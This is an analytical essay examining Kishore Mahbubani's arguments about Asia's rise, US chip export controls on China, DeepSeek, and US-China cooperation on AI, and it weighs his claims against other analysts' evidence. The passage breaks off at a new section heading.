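# Kishore Mahbubani on artificial intelligence and the rivalry between the United States and China

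## Who Mahbubani is and what he argues about Asia's return

Kishore Mahbubani is a former Singaporean diplomat who writes about the movement of power from the West to Asia. He served in Singapore's foreign service from 1971 to 2004. According to E-International Relations' *Interview* (2025), his posts included Phnom Penh during the Cambodian civil war, two terms as ambassador to the United Nations (1984–1989 and 1998–2004) and, between those terms, four years as the foreign ministry's permanent secretary. He presided over the UN Security Council in January 2001 and May 2002. In 2004 he became the first dean of the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, a post he held until 2017. He is now a fellow at the university's Asia Research Institute.

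China Books Review (2024) credits Mahbubani with ten books, including *Has China Won?* (2020) and a memoir, *Living the Asian Century* (2024). In *The Asian 21st Century*, Mahbubani (2022) traces his argument about Asia's return to "The West and the Rest", an essay he published in 1992, before most of those books. In those years he was arguing against Francis Fukuyama's "The End of History", which he reads as a claim that every society could progress only by copying Western liberal democracy. Mahbubani thinks this idea made Western elites complacent just as China and India were opening their economies.

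Mahbubani told an audience at the Asia Society in New York that he was not a China expert but "a China observer", according to The Singju Post's transcript of the debate, *The United States, China, and the Future of the Global Order* (2024). He said Southeast Asians have to observe China because they live next door. His evidence is also an observer's: trade and output statistics, long historical comparisons, and what leaders and officials have told him in private.

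### The return to a "normal world"

Mahbubani starts his argument with history, writing in *The Asian 21st Century* that the world's largest economies were Asian from the year 1 to 1820. In early 2026, on the Chicago Council on Global Affairs podcast episode *Is the West Ready for an Asian Century?*, he named them as China and India and described the present shift as a return to "the normal world". In his view, the two centuries of Western dominance are an exception that is now ending. He gives the West credit for Asia's revival, since Asian societies succeeded partly by learning Western practices such as free-market economics.

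Mahbubani concludes more from the history than it supports. Before industrialisation, income per head differed far less between large societies than it does now, so the countries with the most people tended to have the biggest economies. This shows that population decides the ranking when productivity is roughly equal, but not that productivity will become roughly equal again.

Mahbubani's second argument is arithmetical, and he and the physicist Steve Hsu worked through it on Hsu's podcast in 2022 (Manifold's *Kishore Mahbubani*). China has about four times the population of the United States, so its economy becomes the larger one once its output per head passes a quarter of the American level. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore have all passed that mark, and Mahbubani thinks it is inevitable that China will too. This argument is much stronger than his appeal to the year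 1, though it depends on China continuing to follow its smaller neighbours.

China's recent record gives some reason for caution. In a 2024 interview with the South China Morning Post, *China's 'wiser' long-term strategy paves way to No 1 world power*, Mahbubani conceded that China had "slipped back" against the United States in output at market prices. He named a property slump, weak business sentiment and falling foreign investment, and judged all three cyclical. At the Asia Society seven months earlier, he had also listed demographic challenges among the economy's serious problems, and an ageing population is not a cyclical problem.

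Mahbubani's favourite figure is China's share of world manufacturing. He told the Chicago Council that it was 5% in 2000, is 30% now and could reach 45% by 2030. The India Forum's *China's Rise to Dominance* supports the present figure, putting the share at a third. In testimony to a US congressional commission, the sociologist Kyle Chan (2025) also cited a United Nations projection of China's share. But to reach 45% by 2030, the share would have to rise by more than three percentage points a year, and on Mahbubani's own numbers it has risen by only about one a year for a quarter of a century. At that pace it would reach roughly 35% by 2030.

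Some of his other figures vary between sources. In the Chicago interview he said the European Union's economy was eight times the size of China's in 2000, while in Die Presse (2026), an Austrian newspaper, he put Europe's at about seven times. He says the two are now about level. Mishal Husain, who interviewed him for Bloomberg's *China Can No Longer Be Stopped* (2026), checked several of his claims. She found that the World Bank accepts his figure of 800 million Chinese lifted out of poverty, but corrected his statement that only China stood up to Donald Trump's tariffs, because Canada had also retaliated.

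### A civilization, a rival and a missing strategy

In *Can America Lose to China?*, Mahbubani writes that Americans see the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as their competitor, when the real rival is a four-thousand-year-old civilization. The writer Derek Sivers records the same idea in his reading notes on *Has China Won?*, writing that the CCP functions as the "Chinese Civilization Party" (Sivers). The distinction matters for Mahbubani's forecast because Washington could hope for a communist system to collapse as the Soviet one did, but it has no such hope with a civilization recovering from two bad centuries. Such a civilization also has less reason to convert anyone else.

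Mahbubani argues that the United States and China clash because the strongest state always tries to keep its place, whoever the challenger is. He told Husain that geopolitics is sadly "a zero-sum game", in which a side gains only what the other loses, and that American policy stays the same under Trump or Joe Biden because personalities do not drive it.

He does not hold to this consistently. On the Chicago podcast he said that officials in the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA treat American primacy (being the single most powerful state) as a religion, and that Trump does not share their view. In Die Presse he praised Trump for dealing with China less ideologically than Biden had. Perhaps the rivalry is structural but its intensity depends on leaders. That would fit the conclusion of *Has China Won?*, quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, that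 a major contest is "both inevitable and avoidable". But the "logic of geopolitics" would then explain less than he claims. The same reviewer notes that Mahbubani also blames Beijing for alienating American business through forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property.

The last step in his argument is that Washington entered the contest without a long-term strategy. Mahbubani credits the point to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who made it to him over lunch in March 2018. Mahbubani usually presses it by asking what an American victory would consist of. He says the United States cannot stop China's growth, because that depends on the Chinese themselves, and cannot overthrow the Communist Party, because only the Chinese people could do that. He adds that it cannot isolate a country that trades with more of the world than it does.

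The list leaves out a narrower aim. A government could accept that China will grow and still try to keep a lead in a few technologies, which might succeed even if any attempt to stop China's growth must fail. Mahbubani has discussed such a policy, telling the South China Morning Post that Biden's "small yard, high fence" approach was meant to deprive China of sophisticated technologies. At the Asia Society, though, he mentioned chips only as a possible sign that Washington wanted to stop China's growth altogether.

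### Respect for America, scorn for Europe

Mahbubani does not predict American collapse. He told the podcaster Max Chernov, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that the key message of the first part of *Has China Won?* is "never underestimate the United States of America". He marvelled that Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook had grown from nothing into some of the world's biggest companies, and credited a "Darwinian" economy that lets even a company like Kodak die. But he worries about plutocracy, a society run for its wealthiest members, in which the poorer half has seen little improvement for decades.

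His estimate of the gap between the two powers has varied. In *2029, the Great Asian Renaissance*, Mahbubani (2019) wrote that the two leading powers of 2050 were likely to be China and India. In December 2025 he told Chernov that the top three economies of 2050 would be the United States, China and India. In May 2026 he told Bloomberg that China had reached "near parity" in the scope and scale of its power. Less than three weeks later, Die Presse published his view that the United States was far ahead in many areas, militarily and economically, and would remain the world's superpower for at least another decade or two. The last two statements are consistent only if he was using "near parity" loosely.

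Mahbubani does not show Europe the same respect. He told Die Presse that Asians see it as a museum, and he complained to Chernov about "incredibly stupid" European leaders who criticise Chinese investment in Africa even though African development would ease migration to Europe. *Kishore's World* (2013), a critique in the *Journal of Democracy*, accused him of reducing a complex world to "the West" against "the Rest". That criticism only partly applies to his recent interviews, in which he divides the West in two but still presents the Rest as more united than it probably is.

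### Schell's objection

That weakness showed in the Asia Society debate. Mahbubani's opponent, the China scholar Orville Schell, accepted that China had every right to be a great power but objected that it is not just another one. He argued that under Xi Jinping it has become a very different Marxist-Leninist state, in pursuit of "a new kind of techno autocracy", and that its neighbours have reason to be uneasy.

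Mahbubani replied that most governments do not judge one another's political systems, a principle they wrote into the UN Charter. He said that China's political system had not stopped the United States from courting Mao in 1971, and that Washington was now seeking closer ties with Vietnam, which is also ruled by a communist party. Schell answered that Vietnam does not threaten Taiwan or press claims against the Philippines and India. Mahbubani also said that China's Communist Party was an instrument for reviving a civilization, and that leaders who had met Xi found him sober and reasonable.

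He conceded that China had been "far too assertive" in the South China Sea and that its nine-dash line, the boundary it draws around most of that sea, had no basis in international law. He believes that no great power is benevolent and that small states must manage the ones they face.

Schell had the stronger argument on one point. Mahbubani often says that the 12% of humanity living in the West sees China differently from the other 88%, but India and the Philippines belong to the 88% and both have territorial disputes with Beijing. His point about non-interference is stronger as a description of how governments behave, since many trade with China whatever they think of its system. But it does not address the worry about what that system might do with new technology, and he never discussed the "techno" half of Schell's phrase.

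### The place of AI in his work

AI barely figures in these arguments. Mahbubani's remarks on it are brief and chiefly concern chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments. None of the 43 essay titles in *The Asian 21st Century* mentions AI, and both that book and *Has China Won?* came out before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

The absence of AI from the later interviews is more telling, because by then the subject was hard to avoid. When he listed China's "industries of the future" for Chernov in December 2025, he named solar power, wind turbines, batteries and electric vehicles. AI does not come up in that conversation, in the published text of the Bloomberg interview five months later, or in the titles on his website's list of recent *Interviews*.

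He comes closest in a December 2025 television interview with China's state broadcaster. According to the summary in CGTN's *Mahbubani* (2025), he said efforts to contain China's scientific and technological progress would fail, and cited its advances in robotics and space technology.

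## Why he thinks chip restrictions cannot hold back Chinese AI

Companies train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips at a time, and more computing power ("compute") generally produces a better model. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Joe Biden's National Security Council, explained how Washington uses this supply chain. Nobody can make an advanced chip without American technology, so the US government claims control over the chip even if a foreign company designs and builds it. The first Trump administration used this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. In October 2022,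 a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration applied it to certain advanced chips for all of China.

Washington then tightened the controls, but since 2025 its policy has swung back and forth. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump's officials also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to get around the limits, in April 2025, then allowed it again in July. In December they agreed to sales of the H200, which McGuire considers far more advanced than any chip the Biden administration would have allowed.

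The H200 deal soon stalled. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington began reviewing export applications one by one in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government could charge a 25% tariff. Beijing then restricted the imports, and by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping them.

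A day earlier, the US government had moved to close another route, by which Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad. According to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026), overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

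### The argument from history

In May 2022, before the October 2022 controls existed, Mahbubani and Chan (2022) wrote in *The lose-lose tech war* that if the United States and China tried to block each other's advance across the board, they would probably fail and end up hurting themselves. Tony Chan was president of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. In the opening paragraphs, which CIRSD's *The Lose-Lose Tech War* reproduces, they base this prediction on China's dynamism over four decades and on work by Graham Allison of Harvard, who found that China already led in some races.

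Chan and Mahbubani made the argument more fully in September 2023, with the investor Ben Harburg. *America Can't Stop China's Rise* (Chan, Harburg and Mahbubani 2023) lists technologies that other powers had tried to keep from China. The Soviet Union withheld nuclear weapons technology, but China tested a bomb in 1964. The Clinton administration restricted satellite technology in 1993, but thirty years later China had 541 satellites. After Washington limited China's access to GPS data in 1999, China built BeiDou, a navigation system with more satellites than GPS.

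This record is good evidence that the Chinese state usually gets a technology eventually, but weaker evidence of how long that takes, and thirty years is a long time in AI. Quantity also matters more for chips than for bombs or satellites. A few hundred warheads can deter an enemy and 45 satellites can run a navigation system, but AI companies need millions of chips, and better ones every year.

Chan and his co-authors are also inconsistent about the aim they criticize. They first write that Washington has decided to "slow" China's rise, then a few paragraphs later that it is trying to "stop" China's growth. Mahbubani likewise moved from chips to growth at the Asia Society in March 2024, where he said that stopping China "can't be done," according to The Singju Post's transcript.

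American officials had described aims that fell well short of stopping China's growth. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the goal was "as large a lead as possible" in key sectors such as AI, according to The Star's *The China trade deal can’t go soft on chips* (2025). In April 2023 he described a much narrower aim, saying the controls were for technology that could tilt the military balance.

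Mahbubani doubts such assurances. In *Containment of China will only lead to US being isolated*, an interview with the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, he said that trying to stop the supply of chips is containment, whatever the US government calls it. He may be right about the motive, but whether the controls can delay Chinese AI is a separate question.

### What the 10% and the 50% could measure

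In a 2025 Current Affairs interview, *Kishore Mahbubani on China’s Rise, America’s Dysfunction, and the Need for Cooperation*, he said that China had gone from 10% of the semiconductor market to 50%, and that the Biden administration's efforts had therefore failed. He gave no source or dates for these figures and did not explain what kind of share he meant.

He might have meant purchases. China buys more chips than any other country, but that is a sign of dependence. Or he might have meant manufacturing, where a high figure would be most plausible for the older, simpler chips used in cars, household appliances and telecoms equipment. The American controls don't cover most of those, and a country could make half the world's supply of them and still struggle to make a good AI processor.

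The figure cannot be China's share of the world's AI chips. McGuire estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and he calls his assumptions generous. The figure could perhaps be Chinese companies' share of AI chips sold in China. If so, part of the increase would be a direct result of the controls, because Washington is keeping Chinese makers' strongest competitor out of that market. The figure also would not show whether Chinese AI companies had as much compute as they needed.

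### Lost sales and lost research

Mahbubani told Current Affairs that the United States was also hurting itself. He said that American companies that lose 30% of their revenue lose their entire research and development budget, and with it their ability to compete.

To check this, suppose a chip company has sales of 100, spends 20 on research and has a gross margin of 60%, which leaves 60 after the cost of making its chips. If it loses 30 of its sales, it no longer has to make those chips, so its gross profit falls by 18, to 42. That loss is nearly as big as the research budget, which may be what Mahbubani had in mind. But the company still has 42 from which to pay for research. If it keeps spending a fifth of its sales on research, that spending falls from 20 to 14, which is a painful cut but far from a total loss.

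His earlier essay with Chan and colleagues gives a more moderate estimate. It cites a US Chamber of Commerce calculation that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American companies $83 billion a year in revenue and at least $12 billion in research. Washington has never imposed a complete ban. Two of the companies the essay names as most exposed, Qualcomm and Intel, mainly sell chips for phones and computers, not the AI processors that the controls target.

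The argument also depends on nobody else wanting the chips. Chan and his co-authors wrote that there was "no other global demand base to replace China", which then accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's sales. The AI boom has since proved them wrong about Nvidia. Its annual accounts show that sales rose from about $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later. Over the same period its research spending nearly doubled, from about $7 billion to about $13 billion, even though it fell from more than a quarter of sales to a tenth.

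The controls may still have cost Nvidia revenue, since it might have grown even faster with China open. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that a backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for it. While customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it cannot sell in China. Mahbubani's warning would be much more serious if demand for AI slumped.

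### What DeepSeek proved

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that began as a hedge fund's side project, released an impressive model at the start of 2025, more than two years after the controls began. Mahbubani did not cite it immediately. On 12 February he spoke for an hour at an online event about his memoir. He insisted that nobody can succeed in containing China, but did not mention DeepSeek, chips or AI, according to the Quincy Institute's transcript, *Living the Asian Century* (2025).

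He took up the subject that spring at the Boao Forum, a conference in southern China. Wang (2025), in *Scholar*, quotes him as saying that the United States had thought it was "so far ahead" in AI and that China could not catch up because of the chip restrictions. Wang also reports that he found DeepSeek's rapid rise to "performance parity" with American models particularly impressive, but those words are a paraphrase by the newspaper, the Chinese state-owned China Daily. The remark about overconfidence is safer to attribute to him because it is in quotation marks.

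It is also the better of the two claims. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them because of DeepSeek. The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026) reports that by May 2026 he had argued in the New York Times that they had failed. On the podcast with McGuire, he estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, though McGuire said the gap was hard to measure. In December 2026 the best Chinese models still trailed by some months, so "parity" overstates their position, but the American lead is much smaller than supporters of the controls must have hoped.

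How Chinese companies stayed so close matters a great deal to Mahbubani's argument. McGuire said that in early 2025 a company could still build a good model with relatively few chips, and that private estimates put DeepSeek's true costs at around $500 million, far above the headline figures. Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. Months before the November rule, McGuire said that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud service. Smuggling adds to the supply, and US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, but does not explain how anyone established this.

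Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models. In a technique called distillation, they ask a stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers, which saves compute and expensive human expertise.

A Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips in Malaysia is evidence that the controls had gaps, but not that China can manage without the chips. Yet Washington let Chinese companies keep using the chips through cloud services for four years, and it is fair to judge a policy by how governments carry it out. Mahbubani's scepticism about American strategy fits these facts better than his suggestion that chip restrictions are futile.

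### The case that the controls work

McGuire makes the strongest case for the controls, though he helped to run them and so has a stake in their success. He set out the numbers in autumn 2025 in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. A country's supply of compute depends on the quality of its chips multiplied by the number it can make, and he thinks China is falling behind on quality and cannot make up for it with quantity.

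Huawei's published plans support him on quality. Its best chip in 2025 roughly matched, on paper, an Nvidia chip that was three years old, and Huawei did not plan to sell a better one until the end of 2027. Nvidia's best chip would by then be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, according to the two companies' plans. McGuire gave a lower figure in the 2026 podcast, a fivefold gap growing to seventeenfold within two years, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but both estimates show the gap widening.

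He then calculated that if Nvidia made 7 or 8 million chips in 2027, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, Huawei would need about 200 million to match it. Even if a high share came out without defects, that would take 11 million silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. TSMC produces about 17 million wafers a year for all kinds of chips.

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Mallaby that stacking many weaker chips in a data centre can get around the lack of cutting-edge ones. McGuire agrees, and his calculations assume that Huawei loses nothing by doing it, but he argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips.

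The most persuasive evidence is what happened to Huawei. According to McGuire, in 2019 it designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC manufactured it. Then the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the one it produced then was substantially worse than its rivals. Its engineers still knew how to design chips, but they had lost the factory that made them, and four years later China still had no equal replacement.

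These figures compare only what two companies produce, and leave out the imported, smuggled and rented chips that Chinese developers can also use. This probably explains how China can have models only months behind when its leading chipmaker produces 4% of Nvidia's compute. McGuire expects keeping up to become harder for China, because each generation of models needs more chips than the last. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a reasonable period. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2028, his argument will look much weaker.

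### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Mahbubani's best reply is that the restrictions may give the United States a temporary advantage but do it lasting harm. Chan and colleagues argued that China had been content to buy American chips until Washington began cutting off its companies, and that the United States was "goading" it into self-sufficiency far earlier than it would otherwise have tried. They pointed to the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that Huawei released in 2023 with a Chinese-made 5G chip.

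"Content" is an overstatement, since Huawei was already designing its own AI chips in 2019. But it was happy to have them made in Taiwan until the American restrictions forced it to rely on Chinese factories, which gained a large customer they might not have won in open competition.

Events in 2026 support his view more strongly than the evidence he had in 2023. When Washington finally offered a good chip, Nvidia's H200, Beijing turned most of the supply away, although Chinese companies were short of compute. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The sacrifice was large, since the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equalled the number of AI chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in all of 2026, and the H200 is the better chip. A government prepared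 to give up that much is unlikely to depend on Nvidia again, even if Washington drops every restriction.

It also means the United States is no longer solely responsible for China's shortage of compute. Beijing is accepting slower progress now in the hope of independence later, and nobody knows whether this will work. McGuire calls advanced chips the hardest product on earth for China to make alone, because it cannot buy the most complex machines for making them. Chan and his co-authors described a full Chinese chip industry as a "long-term inevitability" but gave no date. Huawei's published plans run to 2028 and do not show it catching up with Nvidia by then.

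## Whether either country can win, and his case for cooperation on AI

Mahbubani does not appear to have said publicly whether the United States or China can win an AI race. His general views suggest an answer, but it depends on what winning means, which could be having the best models, holding primacy, or building a society that serves its people better than its rival does.

Politicians often equate leading in AI with winning the wider rivalry. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Trump telling reporters in July that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". Trump apparently meant that the country with the best models would become the dominant power. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article from the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look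 like.

### Models, rank and prosperity

Mahbubani has said little about who will have the best models, except that Washington overestimated its lead. His wider comparisons of the two countries somewhat favour the United States on this question. Novales reports in *Despite their competition, the US and China should ‘behave rationally’* on a talk Mahbubani gave in Hong Kong before the 2024 US election. Mahbubani said American strengths included a culture of innovation and an ability to attract talented people from almost everywhere, and mentioned the Indian-born heads of Google and Microsoft. He listed China's strengths as the age of its civilization, its 1.4 billion people, and their drive to overcome a century of humiliation.

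An AI company would probably prefer the American list. The Chinese list is mostly about endurance. Although Mahbubani has not put it this way, everything he has said is consistent with the United States having the best models for years without that deciding the larger contest.

Rank is different, because only one country can be the most powerful. Mahbubani told a Singapore audience that the United States believes it has "around a decade" to stop China from taking first place, according to Toh's *As US and China play the Great Game, Singapore's prospects remain bright*. Toh also reports Mahbubani's view that the Chinese have no wish to take over America's global responsibilities, since they have enough to do at home. The two countries' aims therefore overlap less, but China could still take first place from the United States without wanting those responsibilities.

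Mahbubani treats economics as positive-sum, meaning that both sides can gain. In the same talk he complained that American consumers were paying for the tariffs on China, and he said that Southeast Asian countries benefit from good relations with both powers. AI could benefit both countries too, through new medicines or cheaper software, for example. But the same technology can affect both a country's prosperity and its rank. A chip sale may enrich the American seller and the Chinese buyer while also helping China catch up militarily. Mahbubani argued in the Bloomberg interview that the two countries' common interests are "far more important" than anything they gain from one-upmanship. A government that fears for its security may not share those priorities.

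### Kennan and the poorer half of America

Mahbubani thinks the most important thing a country can win is the well-being of its own people. He takes the idea from George Kennan, the American diplomat whose thinking shaped US strategy in the Cold War. Mahbubani told Bloomberg that Kennan said the outcome would depend on which society had the "spiritual vitality" to make its people flourish, not on warships and fighter jets. If Kennan were alive, Mahbubani thinks, he would tell Washington to stop adding aircraft carriers and improve the lives of the poorer half of Americans, because "if you succeed in doing that, you win the long-term contest against China."

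Mahbubani thinks the United States can win in the sense of raising its people's living standards. China could win in the same way, since higher living standards in the United States do not lower them in China.

Kennan only partly supports Mahbubani's argument, though. The phrase "spiritual vitality" comes from a 1947 article (Mahbubani says 1949) that also called for the "containment" of the Soviet Union. Kennan wanted both a healthy society at home and firm pressure abroad, and did not think a country had to choose between them. Mahbubani keeps only the first half of this advice. He may be right to, because China trades with far more of the world than the Soviet Union did and is much harder to contain.

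Mahbubani's interviewer, Mishal Husain, traced his claim about the poorer half of Americans to the economist Angus Deaton, who concluded that less educated Americans had seen little or no material improvement for more than fifty years. Less educated Americans overlap with the poorer half but are not the same group. Economists' estimates for the poorer half also vary a good deal with how they count taxes, benefits and inflation.

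AI could matter a great deal to this contest because of its effect on jobs and wages. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, pointed out in September 2026 that higher productivity used to raise wages and create a middle class, but a company using AI may become far more productive without hiring thousands of workers or paying them more. Garekar (2026), in *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit*, reports Balakrishnan's view that China faces the harder dilemma. Its ageing population gives Beijing a reason to adopt AI quickly, but moving too fast could worsen youth unemployment and cause unrest. A country could therefore build the best models in the world and still do badly by Kennan's test. Mahbubani has not made this argument, although it would connect his main concern to AI much more directly than his remarks about chips do.

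### Clinton's advice

Mahbubani often cites a speech that Bill Clinton gave at Yale in 2003. According to *Is the world heading toward order or disorder?* (2023), Clinton advised the United States to prepare for a world in which it is No. 2 by strengthening multilateral rules and institutions. The essay says Clinton "clearly implied" that this was the best way to constrain China, so applying the advice to China is an interpretation of the speech. Mahbubani made a similar point in 2020, in Project Syndicate's *Kishore Mahbubani Says More…*. He said Washington had come to believe that weak institutions served American interests, and that this belief might have had some merit when the United States had no rival.

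Applied to AI, the advice would be to write the rules now. American models are still ahead, so Washington has more influence over common standards for testing or military use than it would after losing its lead. But at the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

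Clinton's advice has two weaknesses. Rules do not restrain a great power that decides to ignore them, as China did in 2016 when it rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea. The advice also appeals only to a country that expects to lose its lead, and a government that thinks AI could make its lead permanent has much less reason to accept limits on itself.

### Whether an early lead could last

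That belief is the most serious challenge to Mahbubani's outlook. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, name Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, among those who hold that the United States must win. He argues that export controls are essential to slow China down. His reason, given in a January 2025 essay, is that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help to build better ones. He presented this only as a possibility.

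A short lead could matter if AI speeds up research. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind. At a steady pace, that gap amounts to six months of progress. But if AI makes research ten times faster, the leader will do work in those six months that would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower speeds up too once it reaches the same level, so the delay in months need not grow. But in the meantime the leader would have far better researchers, hackers and perhaps weapons, and could use them to keep the follower from ever catching up.

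Amodei worries that a lead in AI might enable a country to stop its rivals from catching up, and Mahbubani's long view of history does not answer this. China had time to catch up in nuclear weapons, satellites and navigation because its rivals' lead did not enable them to stop it. The age of Chinese civilization is very little help in predicting the outcome of a contest that a six-month lead could decide.

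Even China's own history counts against patience. Balakrishnan explained Beijing's motives by saying that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and does not intend to miss this one. Mahbubani describes the same period as a "stress test" that China passed. Although China did recover and the Western lead did not last for ever, several generations of Chinese lived and died in the meantime.

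He could make better replies than the civilizational one. New technologies tend to spread slowly through an economy. Electricity took three to four decades to raise productivity, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine. A lead in models might therefore take a long time to become a lead in wealth, although an army or a laboratory could use a powerful model much sooner. He could also cite the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which ended after four years when the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike an atomic bomb, could help design its successor.

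The two countries may also not be running the same race. In QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, disputes the Trump administration's view of AI as a race with one finish line and one winner. He argues that the United States and China are taking different paths to leadership in AI. If so, each might lead in something the other needs.

None of this rules out a lasting first-mover advantage, and nobody yet knows how much AI will speed up its own development. If Trump is right about the stakes, talks become more valuable, because a country that expects to lose permanently has strong reasons to neglect safety, steal its rival's models or even attack. But talks also become harder to hold, since neither side would want to slow down.

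### Is it a race at all?

Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, use game theory to reach a conclusion close to Mahbubani's. They define a race as a contest to be first to something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. They argue that AI models are nearly the opposite. A company can block people from using its model, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one person's use doesn't leave less for others, and anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models.

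Babic and Wong think AI looks more like a "stag hunt", a game based on a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose a hunter gets 3 points for a share of the stag, 1 for a rabbit, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Neither hunter gains by switching alone, whether both are hunting the stag or both are chasing rabbits. A lack of trust keeps them from the better outcome, and talking can help with that. In this comparison, catching the stag means partly developing AI profitably and partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as a military escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other.

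The conclusion depends on the numbers, however. If a country that races ahead while its rival holds back gets 4, because it gains a military lead, then racing is the better choice whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both countries therefore race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and to solve it each side needs some way to check that the other is keeping its word, which friendly conversation alone does not provide.

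Babic and Wong do not rule out this game. Many people can use a model at once, but we can infer little from that about how much a government would gain from having a better one than its rival. Their account fits accidents and trade reasonably well but primacy badly. Mahbubani is more realistic on this point because he accepts that rank is zero-sum. But he has to explain why leaders would ever put another goal ahead of rank, and he told Bloomberg that policymakers are very hard to persuade because the desire to be number one is so deeply ingrained.

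### His call for talks

Mahbubani made his clearest appeal for cooperation on AI in the spring 2025 interview in which he discussed DeepSeek. In Wang's paraphrase, he warned that AI was about to disrupt both domestic societies and international relations, which made constructive dialogue between China and the United States important. The paraphrase is very general, and the published interview moves straight on to tariffs.

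In May 2026 Mahbubani told Bloomberg that the two countries should come together to save the planet from "climate change and other forces". AI may be one of the other forces, but he did not name it.

Six months later he and Li Li published *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026) in The Straits Times. In a G-2, the United States and China would jointly lead on world affairs. The subheading calls for "US-China coordination and leadership, not co-hegemony" on pressing global challenges, and the article opens with Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September. The headline, subheading and opening do not mention AI, so it would be wrong to count the article as a proposal about AI.

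The distinction between leadership and "co-hegemony" matters to smaller countries, which would have to live with whatever the two powers decided. The economist Danny Quah doubts that such an arrangement could work. In *Redesigning International Order for a G Minus World*, Quah (2026) argues that it is becoming impossible for any one state, or any small group of great powers, to supply order for everyone else. Mahbubani has some sympathy with the smaller countries. At a forum held by the Chinese media group Caixin, he said he hoped the six billion people outside the West would urge Washington and Beijing to ease tensions, according to APLN's *Contradictions, Convictions and Conundrums in the Asian Century*.

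Mahbubani does not appear to have discussed the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. "Disruption" more naturally suggests lost jobs, unsettled politics and a changing balance of power. The omission is noticeable because his own research institute published an essay on this danger in August 2026 by Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Greminger argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe and that a shared fear of one may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He supports a global compact under which governments would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards, and on how to respond together.

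Mahbubani's case would be stronger if he took up this argument, because a country that lost control of its own AI would win nothing, whichever prize it was after. The stag hunt is also the better model for this kind of danger, because being first brings no reward.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

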